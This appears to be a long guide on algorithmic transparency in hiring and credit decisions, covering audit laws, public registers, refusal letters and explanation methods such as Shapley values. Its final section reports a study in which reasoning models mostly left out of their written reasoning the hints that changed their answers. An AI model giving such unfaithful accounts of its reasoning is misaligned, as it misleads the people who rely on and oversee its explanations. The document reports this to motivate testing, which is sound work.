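Combining sex and race can reveal gaps that don't appear in the broader groups. In the full example, no sex or race has a ratio below 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. That group has only 17 applicants, so if the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the employer must still publish the group's size, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for omitting the ratio.

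Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, then divides it by the highest share among the groups.

The lender's impact ratio for group B is 52.5% ÷ 70% = 0.75. Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion, so the lender does not have to publish this figure. The law also sets no pass mark. The 0.8 threshold, which the lender falls below, comes from the four-fifths rule.

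### What the ratio hides

A ratio does not show how many people a system turns down. The lender would also have a ratio of 0.75 if it approved 4% of group A and 3% of group B. It could raise the ratio to 0.80 without approving anyone else in group B, by refusing 2,625 more people in group A. New York's requirement to publish the rates and the number of applicants beside the ratio is valuable because a reader could detect this by comparing two years' figures.

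The ratio also does not measure whether the decisions were right. The lender's 0.75 does not prove its model wrong, and a model with a ratio of 1.00 could still make many mistakes in both groups. To judge accuracy, a reader would need an error profile (the rate of each kind of error for each group), which Local Law 144 does not require.

Combining data from several employers can hide opposite biases. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two firms that use the same tool. The tool selects 50 men and 25 women at one firm, and 25 men and 50 women at the other. At each firm, one sex is selected at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5. Together, the firms selected 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, a ratio of 1.00. Both firms could post that combined figure.

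For tools that give scores, the median may be far from the cutoff an employer uses. If 1,000 people from each of two groups apply and half of each group scores above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 people, and 80 of them come from one group, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

Missing data can matter just as much. The city does not let auditors guess an applicant's sex or race, so the calculation excludes people who don't state them. DCWP's CV example has 250 such people. If 25 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.79, other things being equal. Readers cannot check whether this happened, but they can use the published number of unknown cases to judge how wrong the ratio could be.

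The law also does not require ratios for age or disability, so an older applicant could read a perfect set of figures and learn nothing about how the tool treats people her age.

### Why an employer's silence means little

Few employers posted anything at first. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from only five companies in the law's first months, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. These counts are out of date, but the flaw they revealed in the law's design remains.

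It would be wrong to conclude that the other 373 employers were all breaking the law. Under DCWP's rule, a tool falls within the law only if the employer does at least one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

An employer might give a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20%. The score does not outweigh the interview, so the employer can decide that it needs no audit, provided it doesn't use the score to overrule anyone. But if most applicants do about equally well in the interview, the score will determine most decisions.

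Only the employer knows the weights. Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers who counted the 391 employers, said the law gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether it covers them, according to NYSSCPA (2024), New York's society of accountants. The society added that an earlier version of the rule would have covered most such tools.

Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer has no software to audit, has software that falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Published audits are also a biased sample, because an employer that gets a ratio of 0.6 has a reason to reduce the score's official weight, declare itself out of scope and never post the result, while an employer with a ratio of 0.95 does not.

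### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In a report published on 2 December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

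According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the posting of results. A single company may account for several of them. DCWP had largely ignored its own investigation procedures and the city's technology office, which could have helped. It declined to investigate all of the potential violations fully, so it is unclear how many were real.

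DCWP took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted audits. The review therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply, and it could not show how many others should have posted an audit but didn't.

Complaints were unlikely to fill that gap. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer in question. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period. An employer that skips the audit can also skip the notice, in which case applicants never learn that software rejected them and may have no reason to complain.

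DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this is weak reassurance because the agency waited for complaints and lost most of the test calls. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had already told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed.

The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track when each yearly audit is due, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. But it refused to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints or to research why it received so few complaints.

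DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), written for companies the agency might investigate, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities. A council bill from May 2026 would also create an AI oversight office within DCWP to handle complaints. The agency is now better able to find employers that have posted nothing, but neither its larger budget nor the proposed office would require it to look for them.

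Connecticut's approach differs from New York's. Its new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants a tool's name, its purpose and what personal data it analyses, but not to commission a bias audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Applicants there may learn more about the tool than New Yorkers do but still have no figures on how it treats different groups.

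### The UK's two-tier records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in for each algorithmic tool. The Open Government Partnership dates the standard's launch to November 2021. Central government departments and some of the public bodies attached to them must now use it, while councils and police forces may use it voluntarily. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) explains that many public bodies had been unsure how to be transparent about their algorithms.

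Tier 1 of each record is a short account, in everyday language, of what the tool does, why the body uses it and how to find out more. Tier 2 is for specialists and has fixed fields on:

- who is responsible for the tool, including any outside supplier
- how the tool fits into the decision, what staff decide themselves and how people can appeal
- the model and how it performs
- the data used to develop and run it
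- the risks, with any impact assessments

The two tiers follow from *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a public deliberation that the research firm BritainThinks ran for the government. Participants wanted every category of information to be available somewhere, preferably in one central place online. They did not expect to read most of it themselves, but assumed that journalists and researchers would do so and raise the alarm if necessary. A short first tier suits most of the public, with a detailed second tier for those who want to examine the information closely.

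BritainThinks also found that people have very little interest in the subject. It concluded that publication might slightly increase public understanding and trust. A public body's record will therefore probably do little to make people trust a tool.

Exemptions broadly follow the grounds for refusing a freedom-of-information request, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. A body may also withhold details that would help people cheat, such as the signs a fraud detector uses. It should normally leave out the sensitive field and publish the rest of the record, so the public at least knows the tool exists.

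Public bodies had published 125 records by April 2026. That number is hard to judge without knowing how many tools should have one. The register would cover most qualifying tools if the government uses 150 of them, but fewer than one in ten if it uses 1,500. New York City's register of its own agencies' tools has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reports that it listed more tools than ever in March 2026, but that the city relies on agencies to report their own.

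The Government Digital Service, which is responsible for the UK standard, says that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust. It does not appear to have published the findings. It describes the method briefly and mentions only an analysis of published records. Such an analysis could show whether the records are clear and complete, but measuring trust would require asking people who had read them.

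### Australia's agency statements

Australia has required many national government bodies to publish an AI transparency statement since February 2025. The *Standard for AI transparency statements*, issued by the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, sets out what the statements should cover and how to format them. Each statement describes an agency's general approach to AI, whereas a UK record describes one tool. Someone whose benefit claim was rejected could therefore read the agency's whole statement without learning whether software had scored the claim.

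Many of the statements were hard to find. Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* describes early results in which researchers looked at 224 agencies and easily found only 29 statements. A deeper search brought the total to 101, or about 45% of the agencies, although the policy did not require every agency to publish one.

The full evaluation, *AI Transparency in Practice*, followed in February 2026. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) found that very few agencies had taken the DTA's advice to link to the statement. They could describe 30 bodies only as "potentially" within the policy's scope, so even specialists could not always tell who had to publish. Their research centre, ADM+S, added in *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) that many statements were not informative once found.

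A separate review by Australia's information commissioner, which was not limited to AI, covered 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. For 74% of them, public information did not show whether they had automated any, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Some of those agencies may never have used their authority, so an outsider faces the same uncertainty as someone looking for a New York employer's audit.

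The DTA put links to all the statements on one page a month after the evaluation. DTA (2026) presents the new register as a way to make the statements more visible, and the register should save researchers a lot of searching. It does not improve statements that contain little information. Agencies still publish their statements on their own websites and remain responsible for the content, according to the DTA's *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026) page.

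### The EU database

The AI Act creates an EU-wide public database of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. Under Article 49, the provider must register each system before it goes on the market. Public authorities that use a system must also register their use, with a summary of their impact assessment. These duties begin on 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties for Annex III systems.

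A provider's entry states the system's purpose, the data it uses and, briefly, how it works. It also includes the instructions for use, except for policing and migration systems, whose entries are in a section closed to the public. The entry has no field for an impact ratio or error rates by group. However, the instructions must give performance for specific groups "when appropriate", so some of these figures may become public for the first time. Vendors that do not want them published therefore have another reason to call them inappropriate.

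The database partly solves New York's problem with silence. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt, for example because it does only a minor preparatory task, must register it anyway, so an authority or a journalist can see who has claimed the exemption and question doubtful claims. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement to reduce paperwork, but the amending law of 2026 kept it. The lender's vendor could not claim the exemption, because its model profiles individuals.

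Two gaps remain for anyone investigating the lender. Private companies do not have to register as deployers, so the database will list the vendor's model but not the lenders that use it. The vendor may not even have to register the model if the exemption for older systems covers it.

### What the lender should choose

| | New York City | UK | Australia | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Employers that decide the law covers them | Central government and some related bodies | Many national government bodies | Providers; public authorities that use a system |
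| Subject | One tool | One tool | An agency's approach to AI | One system |
| Form | Required figures in any layout | Fixed template | Free text that follows a standard | Fixed fields |
| Results by group | Required for sex and race | No fixed measure | Not required | No separate field |
| Where | Employer's website | Central website | Agency websites, with a central list since March 2026 | Central database |
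| Who checks | City agency, mostly after complaints | Government's transparency team reviews drafts | DTA checks links; agencies answer for content | National authorities |

None of these rules requires a private lender to publish anything, so the lender can combine the best parts of each. It should report figures in fixed fields, so that it cannot quietly leave out the 0.75, and explain them in free text. A two-layer page, like the UK's records, has room for both.

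| Subject | Short layer | Detailed layer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Software scores every application for a consumer loan | Vendor, model version, list of features |
| Approvals | We approve 70% of group A and 52.5% of group B | Applications and approvals by group; impact ratio of 0.75; number of people whose group is unknown |
| Audit | Our auditor found three failures | The auditor's summary, with sample sizes and any access refused |
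| Repairs | How people with uneven incomes can ask for a review | Each fix, its deadline and whether the auditor has tested it |
| Coverage | No software scores our mortgage applications | Every product, with or without AI, and the date of the last check |

The row on coverage is included because of what happened in New York. If the lender states that it uses no AI for mortgages, readers don't have to guess, and an employee who knows otherwise can point to a false statement. If the lender left mortgages out, there would be no statement to disprove.

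Because publishing is voluntary, the lender may be tempted to skip a bad year. The lender should therefore announce the date of the next report in the current one, and promise to publish on that date whatever the results are. A missed deadline would then give journalists a reason to ask questions. The lender should also keep old reports online. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether the latest ratio improved because the lender approved more of group B or refused more of group A.

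Before the public figures go online, the auditor should recalculate them from the lender's records. She needs a written checklist, since DCWP and the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and reached very different results. The checklist should include the period, the products, the number of people in each group and how missing data was handled. She should also check the live page, in case someone has shortened it.

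The lender should publish the report on a permanent page of its website, with links from the home page and every refusal letter. Few applicants will follow the link, but a debt adviser who sees dozens of these letters probably will. The lender should also offer the figures as a spreadsheet so that researchers can combine them with other lenders' data. If a consumer group or regulator starts a central list, the lender should join it so that researchers don't have to search one lender at a time, as researchers in Australia had to do with 224 agencies. Naming the vendor and the model's version on the page would also let a journalist find any entry for the model in the EU database and ask other lenders that use the model whether they have the same fault.

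## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The lender's public page shows how its system treats applicants in general, but a refused applicant wants to know about her own case. She needs three separate messages. Before she applies, the lender should tell her that software will score her. If it refuses her, it should give her the reasons. It should also tell her how to correct her data and contest the decision.

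Lenders often fail to separate these messages. If a refusal letter tells an applicant that "we use automated tools to assess applications," she learns this too late to apply elsewhere instead, and it doesn't help her work out what to dispute.

Correcting data is also different from contesting a decision. If a credit agency wrongly recorded that a loan applicant missed a payment, she can prove the error with a bank statement and the lender can score her again. If she did miss the payment because she was in hospital, the record is correct, and she needs someone with the authority to overrule the score.

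### The duties in December 2026

| Rule | Notice | Reasons | Correction or challenge | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | That a high-risk system helps make the decision | None | None | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | That automated decision-making exists | Meaningful information about the logic | Human intervention, a chance to comment, a right to contest | Already applies |
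| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | That the applicant can ask for human intervention | A clear explanation of the credit assessment | A chance to comment and a review | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | None specific to AI | The specific main reasons for refusal | None | Already applies |
| California's privacy rules | Before use | The logic and the outcome, on request | Opt-out or human appeal | 1 January 2027 |
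| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Before use | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days | Correction, and human review where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |

According to *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is in use, what it is for and what types of decisions it makes. The EU postponed this duty, along with others, to December 2027.

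It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, and the European Union's amending law postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which do not include Article 86. But those sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that the right covers no systems until those rules apply. The exemption for older systems could also keep the right from applying.

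Article 86 probably matters little for consumer loans, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for credit scoring. Someone turned down for a job is not covered by such a directive and may need Article 86.

Member states must apply the second Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* says that the applicant can ask the creditor for an explanation, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Because a directive works through national law, these rights depend on each country adapting its rules. Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026)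 reports that in October the European Commission gave Spain two months to do so.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that this leads many scholars to doubt the right to an explanation. A lender might try to avoid the rules by having an employee confirm each refusal. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on AI and data protection, concludes that a system can fall under Article 22 even if a human theoretically has a say. The lender's auditor found that reviewers had opened only 30% of the sampled files,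 so the lender would be unwise to claim that people make its decisions. The Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone drafting letters should check the current text.

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a creditor 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. It may not just say that she failed to reach the required score. These rules apply whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision.

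California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring and lending. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. But the state's privacy act exempts personal information that falls under federal financial-privacy law, so the rules may matter more for a lender's job applicants than for its borrowers.

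Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026. According to DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers any system whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so a lender cannot avoid the law by having a person sign off on the decision. A reviewer must look at the primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have the authority to overrule the system.

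The text of the Colorado law is weaker on reasons. The deployer must describe the decision and the system's part in it, and explain how to request the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data used. The text does not require the deployer to name the factors that counted most against the person, although the attorney general must adopt more detailed rules by the same January date. A creditor's federal notice is enough if it also meets Colorado's requirements, but a typical one would have to add the system's role and the rights to correction and review.

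### What the EU Court of Justice decided

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

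An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not given CK meaningful information, or at least had not properly explained why it couldn't. The City of Vienna was supposed to enforce that ruling, but it decided the company had done enough, even though the company had told CK nothing new. CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

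The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR required. On 27 February 2025, the Court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court reasoned that the right exists to help people contest automated decisions under Article 22, which they can hardly do if they don't understand the reasons for them.

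A complex formula fails this test because it is neither concise nor intelligible, and so does a detailed description of every step. If the lender sent its applicant all 400 of the model's coefficients, she would still not know which bill to dispute. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it. For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. It left the national court to decide whether that would be enough for CK.

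The Court also said that if the company had calculated one score for the phone operator and a contradictory one for CK, it had to explain the difference, and that she had a right of access to the credit profile the operator had relied on.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a law because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case. This weighing should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

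Colorado takes nearly the opposite approach, letting a deployer withhold a trade secret on its own judgement as long as it tells the consumer that it has withheld something.

The ruling affects two rows of the lender's disclosure matrix. The lender gave "vendor's trade secret" as its reason for not disclosing the weights, but an authority or court may disagree. Its contract with the vendor must therefore let it give either of them the weights or whatever else explains the score. The lender also planned to tell applicants only whether they were "narrowly below" or "well below" the cut-off. It can still do that in the letter, but an applicant who makes an access request is probably entitled to her exact score. If the lender fears that people will use exact scores to probe the model, it has to persuade the authority that this justifies withholding them.

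### How the lender turns a score into reasons

The applicant scored 571, and the lender's cut-off is 600. The lender explains the gap by comparing her with a reference, a typical approved borrower who scores 630.

| Factor | Reference borrower | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use (share of card limit in use) | 25% | 85% | −34 |
| Missed payments in the past year | None | One | −22 |
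| Age of oldest credit account | 9 years | 14 months | −9 |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €2,700 | +6 |
| Score | 630 | 571 | −59 |

The lender then writes the reason statement in five steps:

1. Remove the factors that helped. Her income added 6 points, so "insufficient income" would be false, however natural it sounds in a refusal letter.
2. Rank the rest by points lost. Credit use comes first, then the missed payment, then the short history.
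3. Decide how many to report. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. This applicant has three, so the lender can list them all.
4. Replace each factor with the fact behind it. "Credit use" becomes "€3,400 of your €4,000 limit on 1 March", which she can compare with her card statement.
5. Look for a change that would have reversed the decision.

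In the fifth step, the lender reruns the model with one value changed. If credit use falls from 85% to 40%, the score rises by 30 points to 601 and she passes. Her limit is €4,000, so her balance would have to be €1,600 instead of €3,400. The lender can therefore tell her that she would have passed if she had owed €1,800 less.

Many changes could reverse a refusal, but some are useless to the applicant. Górski gives the example of telling a 55-year-old that the bank would have approved someone of 50. He distinguishes this from actionable recourse, which means telling people about something they can do, such as cancelling a credit card. The lender should search for changes within the applicant's control and choose the smallest. If age counted against the applicant, the lender must still list it among the reasons, because the applicant may want to challenge it as discrimination.

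A counterfactual explains a past decision but does not guarantee a future one. Paying off €1,800 would have let the applicant pass by a single point, so a slightly higher cut-off or a new model version could undo its effect. She could also bring her card balance down to 40% of her limit without repaying anything, by raising the limit to €8,500. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines gaming as undesirable behaviour that earns an unwarranted result, which would not include reducing a debt.

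### The same refusal in two letters

A bad letter might read:

> Dear customer,
>
> Thank you for your interest in our loans. Unfortunately, your application does not meet our current lending criteria. We use automated and manual processes that consider many factors, including your credit profile. We cannot discuss individual decisions for confidentiality reasons. Our privacy policy has information about your rights.

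Every sentence in the letter could be true, but the lender could send the same letter to all 37,000 people it refuses in a year. The applicant cannot tell from it whether the lender has the wrong income, the wrong payment record or the wrong person. She also doesn't learn whether anyone read her application, and she has to search a privacy policy to find out how to object.

A better letter takes the facts from the master record and the log:

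> Dear Ms Keller, we have refused your application of 2 March for a loan of €6,000. Software scored your application using your form and your record at the credit agency, and your score was narrowly below the level we require. No employee has reviewed your file yet. The fact that counted most against you was that you were using 85% of your credit-card limit (€3,400 of €4,000 on 1 March). The next most important was a missed payment on your phone contract in November, followed by the age of your oldest credit account, which is only 14 months. If you had been using 40% of your limit (€1,600) and everything else had been the same, your score would have been high enough. We cannot promise to approve a later application, because your circumstances or our rules may change. If any of these facts is wrong, you can send us a bank statement or other proof, and we will correct our records and score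 your application again. If the facts are right but you disagree with our decision, you can ask for a review by 2 April, by writing to the address above or calling us. An employee who can overturn the decision will read your file and anything you send us. You can also ask for your score, the data we used and a fuller explanation, all free. If you are unhappy with our answer, you can complain to the data-protection authority.

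This letter is about four times as long as the bad one, but the applicant can act on almost every line. The sentence about the employee has to come from the log. If the lender printed "a member of our team has carefully considered your application" on every letter, the auditor's figures would show that most of those statements were false.

An American version would need some changes. For example, if the lender used a credit score based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act can require it to disclose the score itself, in which case "narrowly below" would not be enough.

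Górski would want the lender to go further. He argues that a technical explanation can be formally correct and still be a "regulatory fiction", because the person learns how the system reached its result but not why that result is legally justified. The Consumer Credit Directive requires assessments to use relevant, accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. The lender could add, "We consider credit use because borrowers close to their limit miss payments more often." It would need figures to support that sentence, and if it cannot find any, it should ask why its model uses the factor. Górski's standard is demanding for a loan of a few hundred euros, but the lender only has to write the justification for each factor once.

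### Where the points come from

Some credit models are simple scorecards, which add or subtract a fixed number of points for each fact. In more complex models, the effect of one fact depends on the others. A missed payment may matter far more for someone who has nearly reached her credit limit, so it isn't obvious how many points to attribute to each fact.

Shapley values are a common way to divide the difference between an applicant's score and a reference borrower's score among the facts about the applicant. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to share a group's winnings among its members, and a popular program called SHAP applies it to models. The method starts with the reference borrower and replaces her facts with the applicant's, one at a time, noting how the score changes at each step. The order affects the result, so the method averages over every possible order.

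The vendor's model produces these scores when only credit use and the missed payment differ from the reference:

| Facts taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 630 |
| Credit use only | 604 |
| Missed payment only | 616 |
| Both | 574 |

If credit use changes first, it lowers the score by 26 points and the missed payment then lowers it by 30. If the missed payment changes first, it lowers the score by 14 points and credit use then lowers it by 42. The average reduction is (26 + 42) ÷ 2 = 34 points for credit use and (14 + 30) ÷ 2 = 22 for the missed payment, which add up to the whole drop of 56. The short history and the income do not interact with anything in this example, so they contribute −9 and +6 in any order, which brings the score to 571.

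In general, for a model with n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S is a set of factors that does not include i, |S| is the number of factors in it, and v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i, and the second is the number of points that i then adds or removes.

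The points always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, which makes them convenient for a letter, but they don't show how the score would change if one fact changed. Suppose the applicant proves that she made the phone payment on time. A clerk might add back the 22 points from the table of reasons, get 593 and tell her that she would still have been below the cut-off. But the model gives 630 − 26 − 9 + 6 = 601, which is a pass, so the clerk would have rejected a valid complaint. The lender therefore has to score the application again whenever a fact changes.

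### Why the ranking can change

The lender chose the 630-point reference, and a different reference can change the order of the reasons. The lender could instead compare the applicant with people who only just passed, whose average is 605 points. Many of them also use most of their credit, and some have missed a payment.

| Factor | Compared with a typical approved borrower (630) | Compared with people who just passed (605) |
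|---|---|---|
| Credit use | −34 | −12 |
| Missed payment | −22 | −19 |
| Short history | −9 | −9 |
| Income | +6 | +6 |
| Applicant's score | 571 | 571 |

The missed payment now comes first. Both rankings are accurate, but one compares her with a typical borrower and the other with someone who barely got a loan. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a creditor compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants.

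This freedom would let a lender choose the reference that produced the least embarrassing reason for each applicant. The lender should therefore use one reference for everyone, record it in the master record and change it only with a new version. It should also avoid comparing people only with their own group. If the model lowered the score of everyone in group B for the same fact, that fact would be missing from their letters, because the reference borrower would share it. A counterfactual is worth including because it does not depend on the reference. Cutting credit use to 40% adds 30 points whichever comparison the lender makes.

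Different methods can also give different explanations for the same applicant. LIME, another popular method, makes small changes to her application and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. This describes how the scoring model behaves close to her case, while Shapley values divide the whole difference between her score and the reference score among the factors. Credit use may lower the score sharply between 25% and 70% but make little difference around 85%, so it could rank first under Shapley values and last under LIME.

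Related facts cause another disagreement. Income and card limits tend to rise together, so a program that changes one without the other creates unlikely applicants, such as someone with a very low income and a very high limit. Some versions of the Shapley method avoid this by keeping related facts consistent, but they can then assign points to a fact the model never uses if it is related to one the model does use. An applicant whose letter listed that fact would waste her time disputing it.

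Exact Shapley values take a lot of computing. Four factors have 16 possible combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so programs often estimate the values from a sample of combinations. Two runs might then rank factors with similar values differently. If credit use lowers the score by 20 points in one run and 18 in the next, while the missed payment lowers it by 19 in both, the lender should present the two factors as equally important.

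*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes accompanying each explanation with a card that describes its limits. It suggests that the provider could supply the cards with its instructions for use and the deployer could build its own explanation from them. The lender could ask its vendor for a card that states the method and the reference and warns staff not to add points back after a correction. Complaints staff would need this card, though few applicants would.

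### Checking whether the reasons are true

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. The EU Court's phrase "actually applied" implies that faithfulness is a legal requirement as well as a technical one, since a plausible reason that played no part in the decision does not describe what the company did. But an applicant has almost no way to check. The Court confirmed that she can verify her own data, but it did not require the company to give her the expert's whole list, so the auditor and the authorities have to test the reasons on her behalf.

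A tester can check each stated reason by resetting it to its reference value and scoring the application again. For this applicant, resetting credit use gives 613, removing the missed payment gives 601, and lengthening her history gives 580. All three scores are above her original 571, so all three facts counted against her. If a letter blamed her job and resetting the job left the score at 571, the reason would probably be false. The test can miss a real reason when two facts have the same effect. For example, if the model deducts 22 points for one or more missed payments, removing one of two changes nothing. The tester should therefore also reset related facts together.

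A faithful explanation can still describe a bad decision. If software misreads an applicant's monthly salary as an annual one, the model penalises her for low income, so "low income" is a faithful reason. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article, reports that three researchers in Germany reached a similar conclusion, that the most popular explanation methods by their mathematical nature cannot show whether a decision was wrong. The lender can partly solve this by printing the value next to the reason. An applicant who reads "your income is €225 a month" will notice the mistake, but she might assume that "low income" alone refers to her real salary.

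A faithful explanation of a correct decision can still be useless to the person affected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the legal scholars Edwards and Veale, argues that an accurate attribution is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest, correct or object. A letter containing only "factor 12: −34" would be faithful, but the person could not use it in any of these ways.

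### When a language model writes the reasons

A lender that uses a language model to turn reason codes into friendlier letters faces quite different risks from a lender that uses one to read whole applications and recommend a decision.

When a language model drafts the letter, the log already contains the true reasons, and the danger is that the model adds others. Given "short credit history", it might write that the applicant "has not yet shown stable financial habits", which is insulting and not in the record. The lender can prevent most of this by letting the model write only the connecting sentences while ordinary software inserts the facts, figures and deadlines. A second program can compare each letter with the log and stop any that contains an extra reason. If there are only a few dozen reason codes, the lender may do better to have a person write one good sentence for each instead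 of using a language model.

If the model itself recommends the decision, there may be no separate record of the reasons. The model also generates its written explanation, which may not state what produced the recommendation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examining cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These percentages come from older models answering exam questions, so they don't carry over to a lender assessing loan applications. But the experiment shows that a model can give a fluent, sensible account of its reasoning that leaves out what changed its answer.

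The lender could run a similar experiment by submitting 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the postcode. If the recommendation differs in 80 pairs but the explanations mention the postcode in only two, the explanations for the other 78 omit a fact that changed the recommendation. To rule out chance, the lender should also submit pairs that are completely identical, because some language models give different answers to the same question.

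Language models may also give better explanations to some people than to others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an organisation could give everyone an explanation and still treat minority groups worse, if their explanations were shorter, more negative or less specific. The paper's measures need only the text, so an auditor can use them without access to the model. At the lender, she could compare letters to group A and group B based on the same reason codes. If the letters to group A usually include a figure to aim for and those to group B only advise "improving your finances", group B has less chance of getting a loan next time, even though every letter is accurate.

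A lender should not send a language model's explanations as the reasons for a refusal until the model passes such tests on the lender's own applications. Asking the model for another explanation would only produce more untested text. A lender that wants reasons it can defend should calculate the score with a model whose inputs it can reset, and use the language model only to word the reasons.

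## Testing whether explanations help people

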